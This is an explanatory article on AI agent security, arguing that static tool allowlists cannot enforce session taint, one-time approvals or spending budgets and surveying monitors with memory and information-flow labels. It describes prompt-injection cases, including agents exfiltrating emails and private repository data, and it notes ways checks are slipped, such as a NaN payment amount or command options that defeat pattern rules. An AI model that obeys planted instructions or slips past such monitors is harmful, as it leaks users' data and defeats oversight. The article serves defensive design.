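# Why static tool allowlists cannot express session taint, one-time approvals and delegated budgets for AI agents

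## What a static tool allowlist decides

A static tool allowlist is a fixed set of actions that an AI agent may take. A program checks each proposed action against the list and refuses any that isn't on it. Companies use these lists for agents that read mail, edit files or pay bills. The program checks each action separately, but many limits that people want to impose cover several actions, such as sending no private documents to outsiders after reading a stranger's mail, making only one payment per approval, or keeping total spending under a ceiling.

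### Agents, tool calls and the monitor

An AI agent is a large language model that works in a loop with tools. A tool is a function that fetches information or changes something outside the model, such as `send_mail(to, body)`. At each step, a control program called the harness gives the model the user's request and the earlier calls with their results, and the model either proposes the next call or declares the task finished (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Sapien*). The model never runs a tool. It produces text in a fixed format, commonly JSON, and an ordinary deterministic program reads that text, makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*). A session is a run of calls that share one recorded history, and its trace is the ordered sequence of those calls.

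Because every effect on the outside world goes through that ordinary program, engineers can put a monitor there. The monitor is a program outside the model that checks every tool call before it runs. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post on the Amazon Web Services security blog, explains that the check is kept outside the model because prompt instructions and trained habits can both fail if the model hallucinates or an attacker reaches it through prompt injection.

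Prompt injection is text planted in a mail, page or file that the agent reads and then treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may act on it. Database software can keep commands apart from data, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so nothing inside the prompt separates the recruiter's words from the candidate's. David C thinks developers may never remove the weakness entirely, and urges them to put deterministic limits on what the system can do after an attack succeeds.

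David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a story from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics in a file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

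The operating system correctly determined that the compiler had permission to write there. But the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and its call to open a file did not indicate which one it was using. An agent that holds a company's payment credentials while it reads strangers' mail is in the same position. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would have had to supply a token for the billing file and could not have done so. Hardy left it as an exercise for the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem.

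### The list as a function of one request

An allowlist is a function that takes a single request and returns one of three answers:

*f*(who, tool, arguments) → allow, deny or ask

Here *who* is the user, role or agent behind the call, and *ask* means that a person must confirm it. A static allowlist is the simplest stateless policy, meaning that its decision depends only on the current request and not on earlier calls. A trace, or sequence of calls, gets through if *f* returns allow for each call on its own.

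The simplest allowlists contain only tool names. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three popular toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three control which tools the model may use, but by default none checks the values inside a call against a policy before running it. In a test with a mock merchant account, LangChain carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker, because the tool was allowed and the account number was well formed. Mellafe Zuvic's own monitor, ScopeGate, adds sets of permitted values for chosen arguments and a ceiling on the amount of each payment. A prototype let through a payment whose amount was NaN, the floating-point value for "not a number", because a simple comparison with the ceiling did not catch it.

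Other lists match arguments by pattern. In *Permissions*, the manual page for Docker's agent runner, the entry `shell:cmd=ls*` lets an agent run any shell command that begins with `ls`, and `shell:cmd=sudo*` under the heading "deny" blocks commands that request administrator rights. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses the form `Bash(git log *)`. Docker's runner checks deny entries first, then allow, then ask, while Claude Code checks deny, then ask, then allow. If a list allows every `git` command but asks about `git push`, Docker's runner pushes without asking, while Claude Code waits for a person's approval.

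Some allowlists depend on who is calling. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) surveys classical schemes, including role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to a role such as bookkeeper and whoever holds the role has them. OAuth, the common standard for giving one service limited access to an account on another, uses scopes, which are named permissions that come with the access token an agent presents. One scope might allow reading mail and another sending it. Clients of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to tool servers, should request only the scopes their intended operations need.

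Dedicated policy languages offer the most expressive stateless rules. Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon developed, decides a request from the principal (who is acting), the action, the resource and the context (further facts about the request). It refuses the request if any "forbid" rule matches. Otherwise, it permits the request if any "permit" rule matches and refuses it if none does. One pair of rules in the AWS post permits refunds below $500 and forbids refunds on orders more than 90 days old. The age test works because the request's context includes the current time. A stateless rule can use any fact that another program has looked up and put into the request. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, class Cedar among the stateless allowlists and distinguish it from newer monitors that keep a history of events.

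### What the list does well

An allowlist blocks any tool its author left out, even by oversight. An attacker who controls every word the model reads still cannot reach such a tool, because the model cannot edit the configuration that holds the list. Some products also hide blocked tools from the model. When an agent requests the available tools, Amazon's gateway omits those its rules would always refuse. Claude Code removes a tool from the model's view when a deny rule names the whole tool.

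The function needs no record of earlier calls, so a monitor can evaluate it anywhere, and identical requests always get the same answer. Cedar has no loops and no operations that change stored state, which keeps evaluation fast and lets a program analyse the rules mathematically before anyone uses them. AWS shows several mistakes that this analysis catches. One rule requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at once, so it can never permit anything. Another allows a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, a condition that is always true. In a third case, someone adds a condition to an exception, which appears to tighten it, but the analysis shows that the new rules permit more than the old ones, including an order for 73 units of a limited edition.

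Tiffany and colleagues measured how much protection a tool allowlist gives. For each task, they had a language model list the names of the tools the task required. They assumed an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the list still permitted some sequence of calls that reached the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks in office, messaging, travel and banking settings, the lists ruled out between 82.7% and 86.8% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. On Toolathlon, whose 108 longer tasks draw on more than 600 tools, the lists ruled out 32.4% of 212 attacks.

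The gap comes mostly from whether the attacks need tools that the tasks don't. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, so many of its attacks need a tool that the task never uses. Toolathlon came without attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacker goals that used each task's own tools. An allowlist of tool names helps against attacks that need an extra tool, but hardly at all against those that use the task's own. The 32.4% figure is therefore fair for an attacker who adapts to the list, but it makes the list look worse than it would against attackers in general. Lists that also constrain arguments would presumably do better against both kinds of attack.

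Argument patterns also have a weakness unrelated to memory. The Claude Code manual warns that an entry meant to restrict the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses can fail to match a GitHub download when the command puts an option before the address or stores the address in a variable. Docker tells users not to treat its permissions as a security boundary against untrusted agents. A better matcher, or a sandbox that limits what a command can access, can fix these faults, but even a perfect matcher would not prevent the failures in the next example.

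### An office assistant under three rules

Take an assistant that handles routine correspondence for a small firm. It can read mail, read files, look up suppliers in the firm's directory, send mail and pay invoices. Its owner writes this list:

| Tool call | Answer |
|---|---|
| `read_mail(folder)` | allow |
| `read_file(path)`, for paths in the office folder | allow |
| `find_supplier(name)` | allow |
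| `send_mail(to, body)` | allow |
| `pay_invoice(invoice, account, amount)`, amount up to $200 | allow |
| `pay_invoice(invoice, account, amount)`, amount above $200 | ask |
| anything else | deny |

The owner also wants the assistant to keep three rules:

1. The outside-mail rule. Once the assistant has read mail from outside the firm, it may send out only public content and may pay only accounts taken from the supplier directory.
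2. The approval rule. A payment above $200 needs an approval, and an approval is good for one payment.
3. The budget rule. All payments, the assistant's own and those of any sub-agents, total at most $500. A sub-agent is another agent to which the assistant hands part of its task and authority.

The outside-mail rule is a milder form of a principle that David C takes from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The principle is that a model that processes information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Under it, the assistant could not pay anybody after opening a stranger's mail. The outside-mail rule still lets the assistant do the harmless part of its work.

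Suppose the owner asks the assistant to handle the morning's mail. It calls `read_mail`, and one message, from a stranger, contains a planted instruction to find the latest financial report and send it to a given address. The assistant calls `read_file` on the report, which is private, and then `send_mail` with the report as the body. All three calls match allow entries, but together they break the outside-mail rule. On another day, in a session that has read no outside mail, the owner might want the assistant to send the same report to the firm's accountant, using the same `send_mail` tool. A list could refuse every recipient except a few fixed addresses, but then the assistant couldn't answer new customers.

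*Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (Willison, 2026) reports a similar real case. When a user asked the mail assistant Superhuman AI to summarize recent mail, a planted message led it to submit material from dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's Google Form. Superhuman also used an allowlist, which restricted the sites from which it would load images. The list included `docs.google.com`, where Google Forms store any data sent in an image request. Superhuman has since fixed the fault.

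Failures of the approval rule are harder to notice. A supplier's invoice for $240 comes in, the list returns ask, and the owner approves the payment. In a system that has only the list, the natural way to tell the monitor about the approval is to add an entry that allows `pay_invoice` for this invoice, this account and $240. (When a user of Claude Code answers "don't ask again" to a shell command, the program saves this kind of entry for future sessions in the same project.) The assistant pays, sees no confirmation because the reply timed out, and proposes the identical call again. The entry still matches, so the supplier receives $480. The total is within budget, and the account is the right one. A prompt that halts the call until someone answers avoids the repetition, because the approval applies only to the waiting call. But the harness enforces that limit by keeping track of the suspended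 call, and the list plays no part in it.

Finally, the assistant divides a stack of bills among three sub-agents. Each finds its supplier in the directory and pays $180. No payment exceeds $200, so none needs approval, and the firm has spent $540. Lowering the limit on single payments only delays the overspending. At $166, three payments stay within $500, but a fourth brings the total to $664. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization and name limits on totals as one of the two main open gaps.

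### A leak without an attacker

These failures can happen without malice. Adam and colleagues at Brown University observed a version of the first one with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a model from October 2025. A developer asked the agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an existing one, and later to publish the project on GitHub. The file contained a private API key, a secret credential for an outside service. The agent copied the file in one call and used `git` commands in another to publish the project with the key included. The researchers had made the agent aware of the key. Copying a configuration file and publishing a project at the developer's request are both ordinary steps.

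They then recorded the session and replayed it under different protections, alongside a harmless variant in which the file held only a debugging setting. A sandbox with fixed rules let both versions through because it could not detect that the file was sensitive. Cutting off the network would have blocked the harmless publication too. The group's prototype, which chose new restrictions for each call, allowed the harmless version and stopped the leak by hiding the one file from `git`, so the rest of the project was still published. The replay covers a single scenario, so it shows that the leak can happen but gives little evidence of how often. The prototype also took its policy from what the group calls an oracle, a stand-in for whatever would have to detect, between the copy and the publication, that a secret had entered the project.

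## Why a rule without memory cannot express the three limits

The office assistant's three failures all occur because the monitor checks each call on its own. Let *A* be the set of calls that a static list allows. The list then permits every finite sequence of calls from *A*, in any order and with any number of repetitions.

Suppose a rule permits some traces and forbids another, and every call in the forbidden trace also occurs in a permitted one. A list that lets the permitted traces through must contain all of their calls, so it also contains every call in the forbidden trace and lets that trace through too. No list can enforce such a rule exactly, and each of the owner's three rules is of this kind.

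| Rule | Permitted | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outside mail | Send the private report to the accountant, then read outside mail | Read outside mail, then send the private report to the accountant |
| Approval | Pay the approved $240 invoice once | Pay it twice |
| Budget | Pay any two of three $180 bills | Pay all three |

The budget rule shows why the proof must consider several permitted traces together. The owner accepts payment of the first and second bills, or of the first and third. A list that allows both pairs must include all three payments, so it also lets the assistant spend $540. If the list left out the third payment, the assistant could not pay that bill even on a day when it had paid nothing else, and it could still pay the other two any number of times.

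The proof applies to any check whose answer depends only on the current request, whether the check is a list of tool names, a Cedar policy with a hundred conditions, or a language model that reviews each call in isolation.

A list can still prevent every violation by forbidding more than the rule does. Schneider notes in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a stricter policy always enforces a looser one, and that the limiting case permits nothing. To keep the outside-mail rule, the office assistant's list must leave out either reading outside mail or both private mailings and payments to accounts missing from the directory. To keep the approval rule, it must leave out every payment above $200, since an entry that permits one $240 payment permits two. The budget rule is the most restrictive, because a list that permits a single $1 payment permits 501 of them. To hold the firm to $500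 by itself, the list must leave out all payments. Some payments could stay if the bank refuses to pay the same invoice twice, but then the bank is keeping the record that the list lacks.

### How much a monitor must remember

A monitor must be in different states after two histories if some continuation is acceptable after one and a violation after the other. The minimum number of states it needs is the largest number of histories that all differ from one another in this way.

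The simplest form of the outside-mail rule needs one bit to record whether the assistant has read outside mail in this session. Each open approval also needs one bit, for used or unused. The budget needs the amount spent so far, which in whole dollars is one of 501 values from 0 to 500. The monitor must distinguish all of them, because after $300 of spending, further payments totalling $200 are fine, while after $301 they break the limit. Storing the amount takes nine bits, or 16 if the budget is kept in cents, which gives 50,001 values.

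With three open approvals, a monitor for all three rules has 2 × 8 × 501 = 8,016 states, which fit in 13 bits. This count assumes the approvals are for actions that cost nothing, such as deleting three files. If they were for three payments of $240, the payments could not all go through on a $500 budget, so some of the 8,016 combinations would not arise.

Schneider's example of a rule whose record grows without limit requires some variable, at every step, to equal the sum of all its earlier values. A spending limit also involves a running sum, but the monitor refuses any payment that would take the sum past $500, so the number it stores stays small. Schneider expected practical security policies to need only modest storage.

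### Security automata

Schneider's general model of a monitor with memory is the security automaton. It has a set of states, one or more starting states, and a transition function that gives the next state, if there is one, for each state and proposed step. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program, allowing a step and updating the state if a transition exists, and stopping the program otherwise. Agent monitors usually refuse the call instead and let the agent try something else, and Schneider shows that adding this option doesn't change which rules a monitor can enforce.

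One of Schneider's examples, which is close to the outside-mail rule, forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, which has no transition for sending. Such an automaton is in effect a set of allowlists, one for each state, with a rule for switching between them. A static list is an automaton with one state. The budget automaton has 501 lists, and when the firm has spent $360, the current list contains payments of up to $140.

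Schneider also proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are rules where any violation happens at a definite point in a run and can't be repaired afterwards. All three limits are safety properties, violated by the mail that carries the private report, the second payment on one approval, or the payment that takes the total past $500. A rule that every supplier must eventually be paid is not a safety property, because however long a supplier has waited, the payment might still come. Monitors can't enforce every safety property. For example, no monitor can guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it can't stop time from passing. Rules that compare one run with another are not safety properties, and *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that some limits on an agent's use of private information are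 of this kind.

### Rights that shrink with history

*Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) describes a similar problem in systems that run code from many sources, such as the Java Virtual Machine. These systems inspected the call stack, the list of functions that have started and not yet finished, and granted only the rights that all code on the stack held. This protects a trusted function when an untrusted one calls it. But if trusted code A calls untrusted code B, B returns, and A then calls C, B is no longer on the stack. B's rights therefore no longer limit what C can do, even though B may have changed the data that A passes to C.

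Their remedy keeps the current rights in an ordinary variable. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system removes from the current rights any that the code lacks. In their example, a library function calls a method and then deletes a file. If the method has no right to delete files, the deletion fails, even though the method has already returned and the library has the right. Code can restore rights that it held to begin with, but only explicitly.

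For an agent, reading an email from a stranger is the equivalent of running untrusted code. The variable that holds the agent's current rights would start with the full set and lose the right to send private documents once the agent read the email. But this mechanism can't count payments, because intersecting the current rights with the same set a second time changes nothing.

An older rule from finance also depends on history. In Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), a consultant who has seen one company's confidential files may not see those of a competitor. If two banks compete, the consultant may open either bank's files first, but may not then open the other's. A static list that allows either first choice must include both banks, so it would let the consultant open both banks' files.

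### What the set of past calls can enforce

To enforce the Chinese Wall, a monitor needs to know only which files each consultant has opened. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies monitors that keep this kind of record. A shallow history is the set of calls the monitor has granted so far, without their order or the number of times each was made. Fong ranked policies by how much information a monitor needs to enforce them. Policies that need full histories are at the top, those that need only shallow histories are in between, and at the bottom are the "memoryless" policies that one-state automata enforce, which include every static list.

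Fong's proof that shallow histories are weaker than full ones uses four events, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The policy permits only the sequences *abcd* and *badc* and their beginnings. After *ab* the next event must be *c*, and after *ba* it must be *d*. A shallow monitor stores the same set, {*a*, *b*}, in both cases, so if it accepts the two permitted sequences it must also accept *abdc* and *bacd*.

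The outside-mail rule depends on order but avoids this difficulty. When the assistant proposes to send the report, the monitor checks whether the set already contains a reading of outside mail. If the assistant sends first and reads afterwards, the set is still empty when the monitor decides. Fong gives "no *b* once *a* has occurred" as an example of a rule that shallow histories can enforce. The recorded event must show that the mail came from outside, and for a call such as `read_mail(inbox)`, that information appears only in the result.

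A shallow history can enforce a one-time approval the first time, but not when the owner later gives an identical approval. Suppose the monitor also adds the owner's approvals to its set of past events, and allows the $240 payment only if the set contains the approval but not the payment. When the bank's reply times out and the assistant tries to pay again, the monitor refuses. A month later, the same supplier sends a bill with the same reference and amount, and the owner approves it. The set already contains both the approval and the payment, so it does not change, and the monitor refuses a payment that the owner has just authorized.

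One repair is to number the approvals and have each payment carry its approval's number, so that no two events are the same. Fong observes that if every event carries its position in the sequence, a shallow history can enforce anything that a full history can. The other repair is to let the monitor erase events, an extension that Fong also analyses. The payment would then erase the approval that covered it, so the monitor would keep one bit for each approval.

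Whether the monitor can enforce the budget depends on whether the payment calls differ. If every payment carries a different invoice number, the set contains each payment with its amount, and the monitor can add them up. If the assistant tops up a prepaid card with three identical $180 calls, the set contains only one such call, and the monitor counts $180 when the firm has spent $540. Letting the monitor erase events from the set doesn't help. In a trace of identical $1 payments, the set is either empty or has one member, but the budget needs 501 states.

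A running total handles repeated payments correctly. It also meets Fong's condition for a usable summary, which is that two histories with the same summary must still have the same summary after the same call is added to each. But a total can't replace the set of past calls, since reading mail and sending a report both leave it unchanged. A monitor for all three limits has to store both the total and the set of past calls.

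The monitor in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) keeps something close to a shallow history. It records the types of action that a session has used, such as "read" or "send to an outsider", and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Muruaga tested it on 544 data-theft cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks. With a complete set of forbidden pairs it blocked every case, but when Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, so the monitor protects only against combinations that someone has listed. The pairs also have no order, so forbidding "read outside mail" together with "send a private file" would stop the assistant from reading mail after it had properly sent the accountant the report. For cases where order matters, the monitor also keeps an ordered history of action types.

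### Attempts to rescue the static list

Developers have several ways to keep a static list and still limit what an agent does over a whole session. Each one either forbids legitimate work or keeps a record outside the list.

Removing a tool prevents every proper use of it as well as every misuse. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent that can send money. Its user asks it once to refund whoever paid last week and another time to summarize the inbox. A fixed list must either allow transfers, which exposes the summary task to theft, or forbid them, which makes the refund impossible. The same problem appeared in their experiments, where a language model chose the tools for each task. In one task, the agent had to carry out a to-do list that had arrived by email. The model left out the tool for sending mail because the user had not asked to send any, and the agent failed when an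 item on the list required a reply.

Splitting a tool into narrower ones makes the list more precise, but the proof still applies to the new tools. The owner could replace `send_mail` with one tool that sends only public documents and another that writes only to the accountant. Tiffany and colleagues point out that narrow tools are much easier to control than general ones, since a monitor can check the recipient and amount of a transfer but can't easily tell what an arbitrary Python program will do. However, if the list contains both "read outside mail" and "write to the accountant", it permits them in either order. A tool that rejects a second payment of the same invoice would solve part of the problem, but only because the tool keeps a record of what it has paid.

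A new list for each task, written by a person or generated by a model from the user's request, limits the damage to what that task's tools can do. Within the task, the list still permits calls in any order and any number of times. For the refund, the shortest workable list of tool names contains "list transactions" and "send money", so a hijacked agent could send any amount to anyone. Conditions on the arguments don't solve this, because nobody knows the right recipient until the agent has read the transactions.

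Tiffany and colleagues compared such lists with their own policy engine, Sapien, which tracks earlier calls and their results. For the refund, it can require the agent to read the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them. Sapien's policies ruled out between 93.2% and 95.2% of the AgentDojo attacks, 7 to 10.5 percentage points more than the lists did, depending on the model. On Toolathlon they ruled out 64.6%, about twice as many as the lists did. The comparison overstates the value of memory alone, because Sapien's policies also restrict arguments, while the lists contained only tool names. Of the Toolathlon attacks that Sapien missed, 84% depended on meaning, such as whether the agent's text was faithful to its source, which can't be determined from a record of calls. Sapien also took longer, averaging 679 seconds per Toolathlon task against 577 with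 a list.

A cap on each call only delays overspending unless something also counts the calls. To keep ten payments within $500, the cap would have to be $50, which would block a $180 bill even if it were the only payment.

**Asking a person every time** makes that person keep the record. The owner would see three requests to pay $180, each reasonable, and would have to remember the first two when the third arrived. If the prompt displays the amount already spent, a program is keeping the record instead. The outside-mail rule would be even harder for the owner to apply, because they would need to know what the assistant had read before it proposed each message.

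**Passing the running total in with the request** is the most promising of these repairs, and it can give exact answers. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, contrast a rule that refuses any transfer above 10 credits with one that refuses any transfer that would take the team's spending in the last 24 hours past its limit. A stateless engine such as Cedar can apply the spending rule if the request includes the total. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the same payment makes a different request when the total is $0 than when it is $360, and the list can treat the two requests differently.

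Giving the rule the running total as an input only moves the record outside the rule. Some program must still add each payment to the total, keep the total between calls and supply the right figure, and the budget is only as reliable as that program. The program can't be the model, because an attacker who controls the model could make it report that the firm has spent nothing. As Peng and Wu note, the policy engine receives a number but doesn't control the record behind it, so two payments that arrive together can both be approved against the same total.

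Adding a counter to each entry makes an allowlist less simple. With a static list, adding an entry can only enlarge the set of traces that get through, but this is no longer true once entries can run out. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a monitor whose permissions have quotas, so that an entry can allow an action once and then run out. In their example, an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and the monitor uses the first entry that fits, checking the entry for B first. Suppose someone widens the entry for B to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened entry and can no longer delete B, although that sequence was allowed before. The agent can also now delete A twice, once under each entry, which was previously forbidden.

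### A different impossibility result

In *SoK*, a survey of the gap between how far people can trust agents and what permissions they give them, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) also argue that static permissions must fail. Their theorem states that no program can predict, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever attempt an action outside its permissions.

The proof uses the halting problem, Turing's result that no program can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Shi and colleagues imagine an agent instructed to simulate a given program and to delete the system's root directory if and only if that program stops. A general method for predicting whether such an agent would attempt the deletion would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

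A monitor doesn't need to make that prediction, because it can refuse the deletion when the agent proposes it. An allowlist that omits the command is enough. Shi and colleagues extend their argument to checks that consider context, reasoning that a harmless command to list files may be preparation for a destructive one. Here too, the monitor can allow the listing and refuse the destructive command when the agent proposes it.

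The limit on static lists, by contrast, applies even to an agent whose every step is known in advance. For example, if a fixed script pays three bills of $180, a list that allows each payment will let it spend $540. A monitor needs only thirteen bits of memory to enforce the office's three rules, although no amount of memory would let it predict the behaviour of every agent.

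## How session taint is recorded and carried forward

The outside-mail rule depends on where data came from, which the calls themselves don't show, so engineers label the data. Each label records how secret the data is and how far its source is trusted, and the software copies the label to anything made from that data. When untrusted or secret data enters a session, the session also gets a label, called the session taint, because that data may influence every later call.

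### Labels and how they combine

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), Denning gave every file and variable a security class. A class can be a level (such as secret or top secret), a set of categories (such as medical and financial), or both. Information may move to a class with a higher level or added categories, but never to one that lowers the level or drops a category.

Denning argued that when a program computes a result from two pieces of data, *a* and *b*, the result should have the lowest class that is at or above the classes of both. This class is called their least upper bound, or join. It can't be any lower, because if the sum *a* + *b* could go somewhere *a* could not, a program could set *b* to zero and send *a* there anyway. Making it higher would protect nothing. If *a* and *b* could each go somewhere but their product could not, a program could send both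 there and multiply them on arrival. A set of classes in which any two have a join and a greatest lower bound is a lattice.

*Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) credits Biba with first observing that the mechanisms that protect secrets can also protect data from corruption. Trust rules restrict where information comes from, whereas secrecy rules restrict where it goes. When data is combined, the result takes the highest secrecy level and the lowest trust level among its inputs.

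Shivakumar and colleagues put both in one label, (*s*, *C*, *t*), where *s* is the sensitivity level, *C* is the set of categories and *t* is a bit that is true if the source is trusted. With ⊔ for the join, two labels combine like this:

(*s*₁, *C*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*s*₂, *C*₂, *t*₂) = (max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂, *t*₁ ∧ *t*₂)

When a text draws on two sources, its label takes the higher of their levels and the categories of both, and it counts as trusted only if both sources do. If the firm's financial report is labelled (private, {finance}, trusted) and a stranger's email is labelled (public, {}, untrusted), a text that draws on both is labelled (private, {finance}, untrusted). The trust bit records only what somebody has declared about the source, so trusted content may still be wrong.

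Some systems replace the levels with a list of people who may read the data, and the join keeps only the people on both lists. Microsoft's developer post *Information-flow control* gives the example of an agent that answers Alex's mail. One message, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and another comes from Marco, who may not see them yet. After the agent has read both, its text may go only to {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. This label stops the agent from sending the figures to Marco, a leak that could happen without an attacker. It also stops the agent from answering Priya on its own, although the figures came from Priya.

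### The propagation procedure

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how an agent's control program can carry labels through a session. In the basic version, the monitor keeps a single label *L* for everything the model has read. *L* starts at (public, {}, trusted), the usual label for the user's own request. The monitor then repeats five steps:

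1. When a tool returns a result, label the result with the join of the labels of the data that the tool read and the arguments that it received.
2. Replace *L* with the join of *L* and the result's label, and show the result to the model.
3. Give the label *L* to the next call that the model proposes, including all its arguments.
4. Compare that label with the rule for the tool.
5. If the label satisfies the rule, run the call and return to step 1. Otherwise refuse the call, tell the model so, and leave *L* as it is.

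For the office assistant, the monitor can refuse any `send_mail` call whose label is both private and untrusted. On the morning the stranger writes, `read_mail` changes *L* to (public, {}, untrusted). Reading the financial report then changes it to (private, {finance}, untrusted), so the monitor refuses to send the report. On a day without outside mail, *L* is (private, {finance}, trusted) after the assistant reads the report, and the report can go to the accountant.

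The same condition would stop an attack that researchers demonstrated on coding agents connected to GitHub. A stranger opened an issue in a public repository asking for information from a private one, and an agent that could read both posted that information in a public comment.

Systems assign the labels in step 1 in different ways. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, though they concede that people may have shared it more widely. GitHub's tool server labels content from public repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private repositories as private and trusted. For tools that supply no labels, Microsoft suggests assuming that every argument may end up in the result, treating results from the open web as untrusted, and treating anything behind a login as private. Later steps cannot correct a label that is wrong at the source.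 For example, if a developer pastes a stranger's text into a private repository, GitHub's scheme labels it trusted.

### Why one outside mail taints every later call

In an ordinary program, the line `c := a + b` shows that `c` depends only on `a` and `b`. A language model computes each word from its whole context, and nobody can yet reliably trace which passage influenced which word. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, other companies and several universities, concludes that for now a model's output must carry the union of all its inputs' labels.

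An agent's session label follows the same rule as Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, a 1970s design that Denning describes. That design gave each running process the join of the classes of every object the process had read, whether or not it had used them.

An outside mail can also affect a call without contributing any text to it. It might persuade the assistant to pay a genuine bill today instead of next week. Denning called such effects implicit flows. For example, the statement `if a = 0 then b := 0` can reveal something about `a`, although it copies nothing from `a` to `b`. The session label covers some of these effects, because it applies to the choice of call as well as to the arguments. It can't cover calls that the agent does not make. If the private report determines whether the assistant sends its usual Monday notice, an outsider who doesn't receive it learns something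 about the report.

Costa and colleagues guarantee only that secret data does not flow directly to outsiders. They rejected a stronger guarantee because it would, in effect, forbid any public write after a call that may read a secret.

Costa and colleagues describe a more precise method by Siddiqui and others. It looks for the messages that influenced a model's answer, then has the model answer again with only those messages in its context. The new answer needs only their labels, since the model never saw the rest while writing it. This requires additional model calls, and it helps only if the task can be done without the tainted messages.

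### One bit, a label per value, or a label per argument

Suppose a regular supplier mails the firm an invoice for $180. The assistant reads the mail, calls `find_supplier` to get the supplier's account, and proposes the payment. The owner's rule permits the payment because the account comes from the supplier directory. Whether the monitor permits the payment depends on how finely it tracks labels.

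The coarsest monitor keeps one bit per session, recording whether the assistant has read outside mail. It can't distinguish a public price list from a private report, or a directory account from one in the mail, so to be safe it must refuse all outgoing mail and all payments once the bit is set. Since invoices arrive by outside mail, the assistant could never read and pay an invoice in the same session. The monitor could allow the payment if it checked that the account was in the directory, which requires no labels. It can't do the same for outgoing mail, because no directory lists every sentence that the firm considers public.

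A finer monitor stores a label for each message or value and gives each call the join of the labels of all its inputs. The assistant can now send a customer the price list, provided the model has read nothing private. But the monitor still refuses the payment, because the invoice number and the amount come from the supplier's mail, which makes the whole call untrusted. The call's label doesn't record that the account, the one argument that matters, came from the directory. If the monitor allowed untrusted payments, a stranger could name the account.

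Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* that this dilemma is unavoidable for any monitor that judges a call by whether it contains an untrusted argument. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize a website and email the summary to the boss. The website should determine the body of the email but not the recipient. In an attack, the website determines the recipient. The legitimate call and the attack both contain an untrusted argument, so the monitor must block both or allow both.

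The most fine-grained monitor gives each argument its own label and requirement. Fan and colleagues assign each argument a role. Recipients, web addresses and bank accounts are targets, which must come from a trusted source. Message bodies and summaries are content, which may come from anywhere. Other roles cover commands, passwords, object selection and settings that change how a tool behaves. The monitor can therefore check the bank account separately and still accept the invoice number and amount from the mail.

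| Call proposed after reading outside mail | Owner's rule | One bit per session | Label per value, joined for each call | Label per argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail the private report to the stranger | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Mail the public price list to a customer | allow | refuse | allow, if the model has read nothing private | allow |
| Pay $180 to the account in the directory | allow | refuse | refuse | allow |
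| Pay $180 to an account named in the mail | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The last column depends on the monitor knowing where each argument came from, which is hard when the model writes the arguments itself. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a monitor that records which earlier calls or part of the user's request supplied each argument, and treats an unknown source as hostile. Fan and colleagues infer the source by looking for exact matches with earlier results, then applying fixed rules, and finally asking a language model about any arguments that remain unclear. On 20 real tools, this process identified the source correctly 77.4% of the time and the role 87.1%. When in doubt, it chooses the less trusted label, so many of its errors should block good calls rather than admit bad ones. But the language model can also label a source as more trusted than it is, and it may have to interpret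 text that an attacker wrote.

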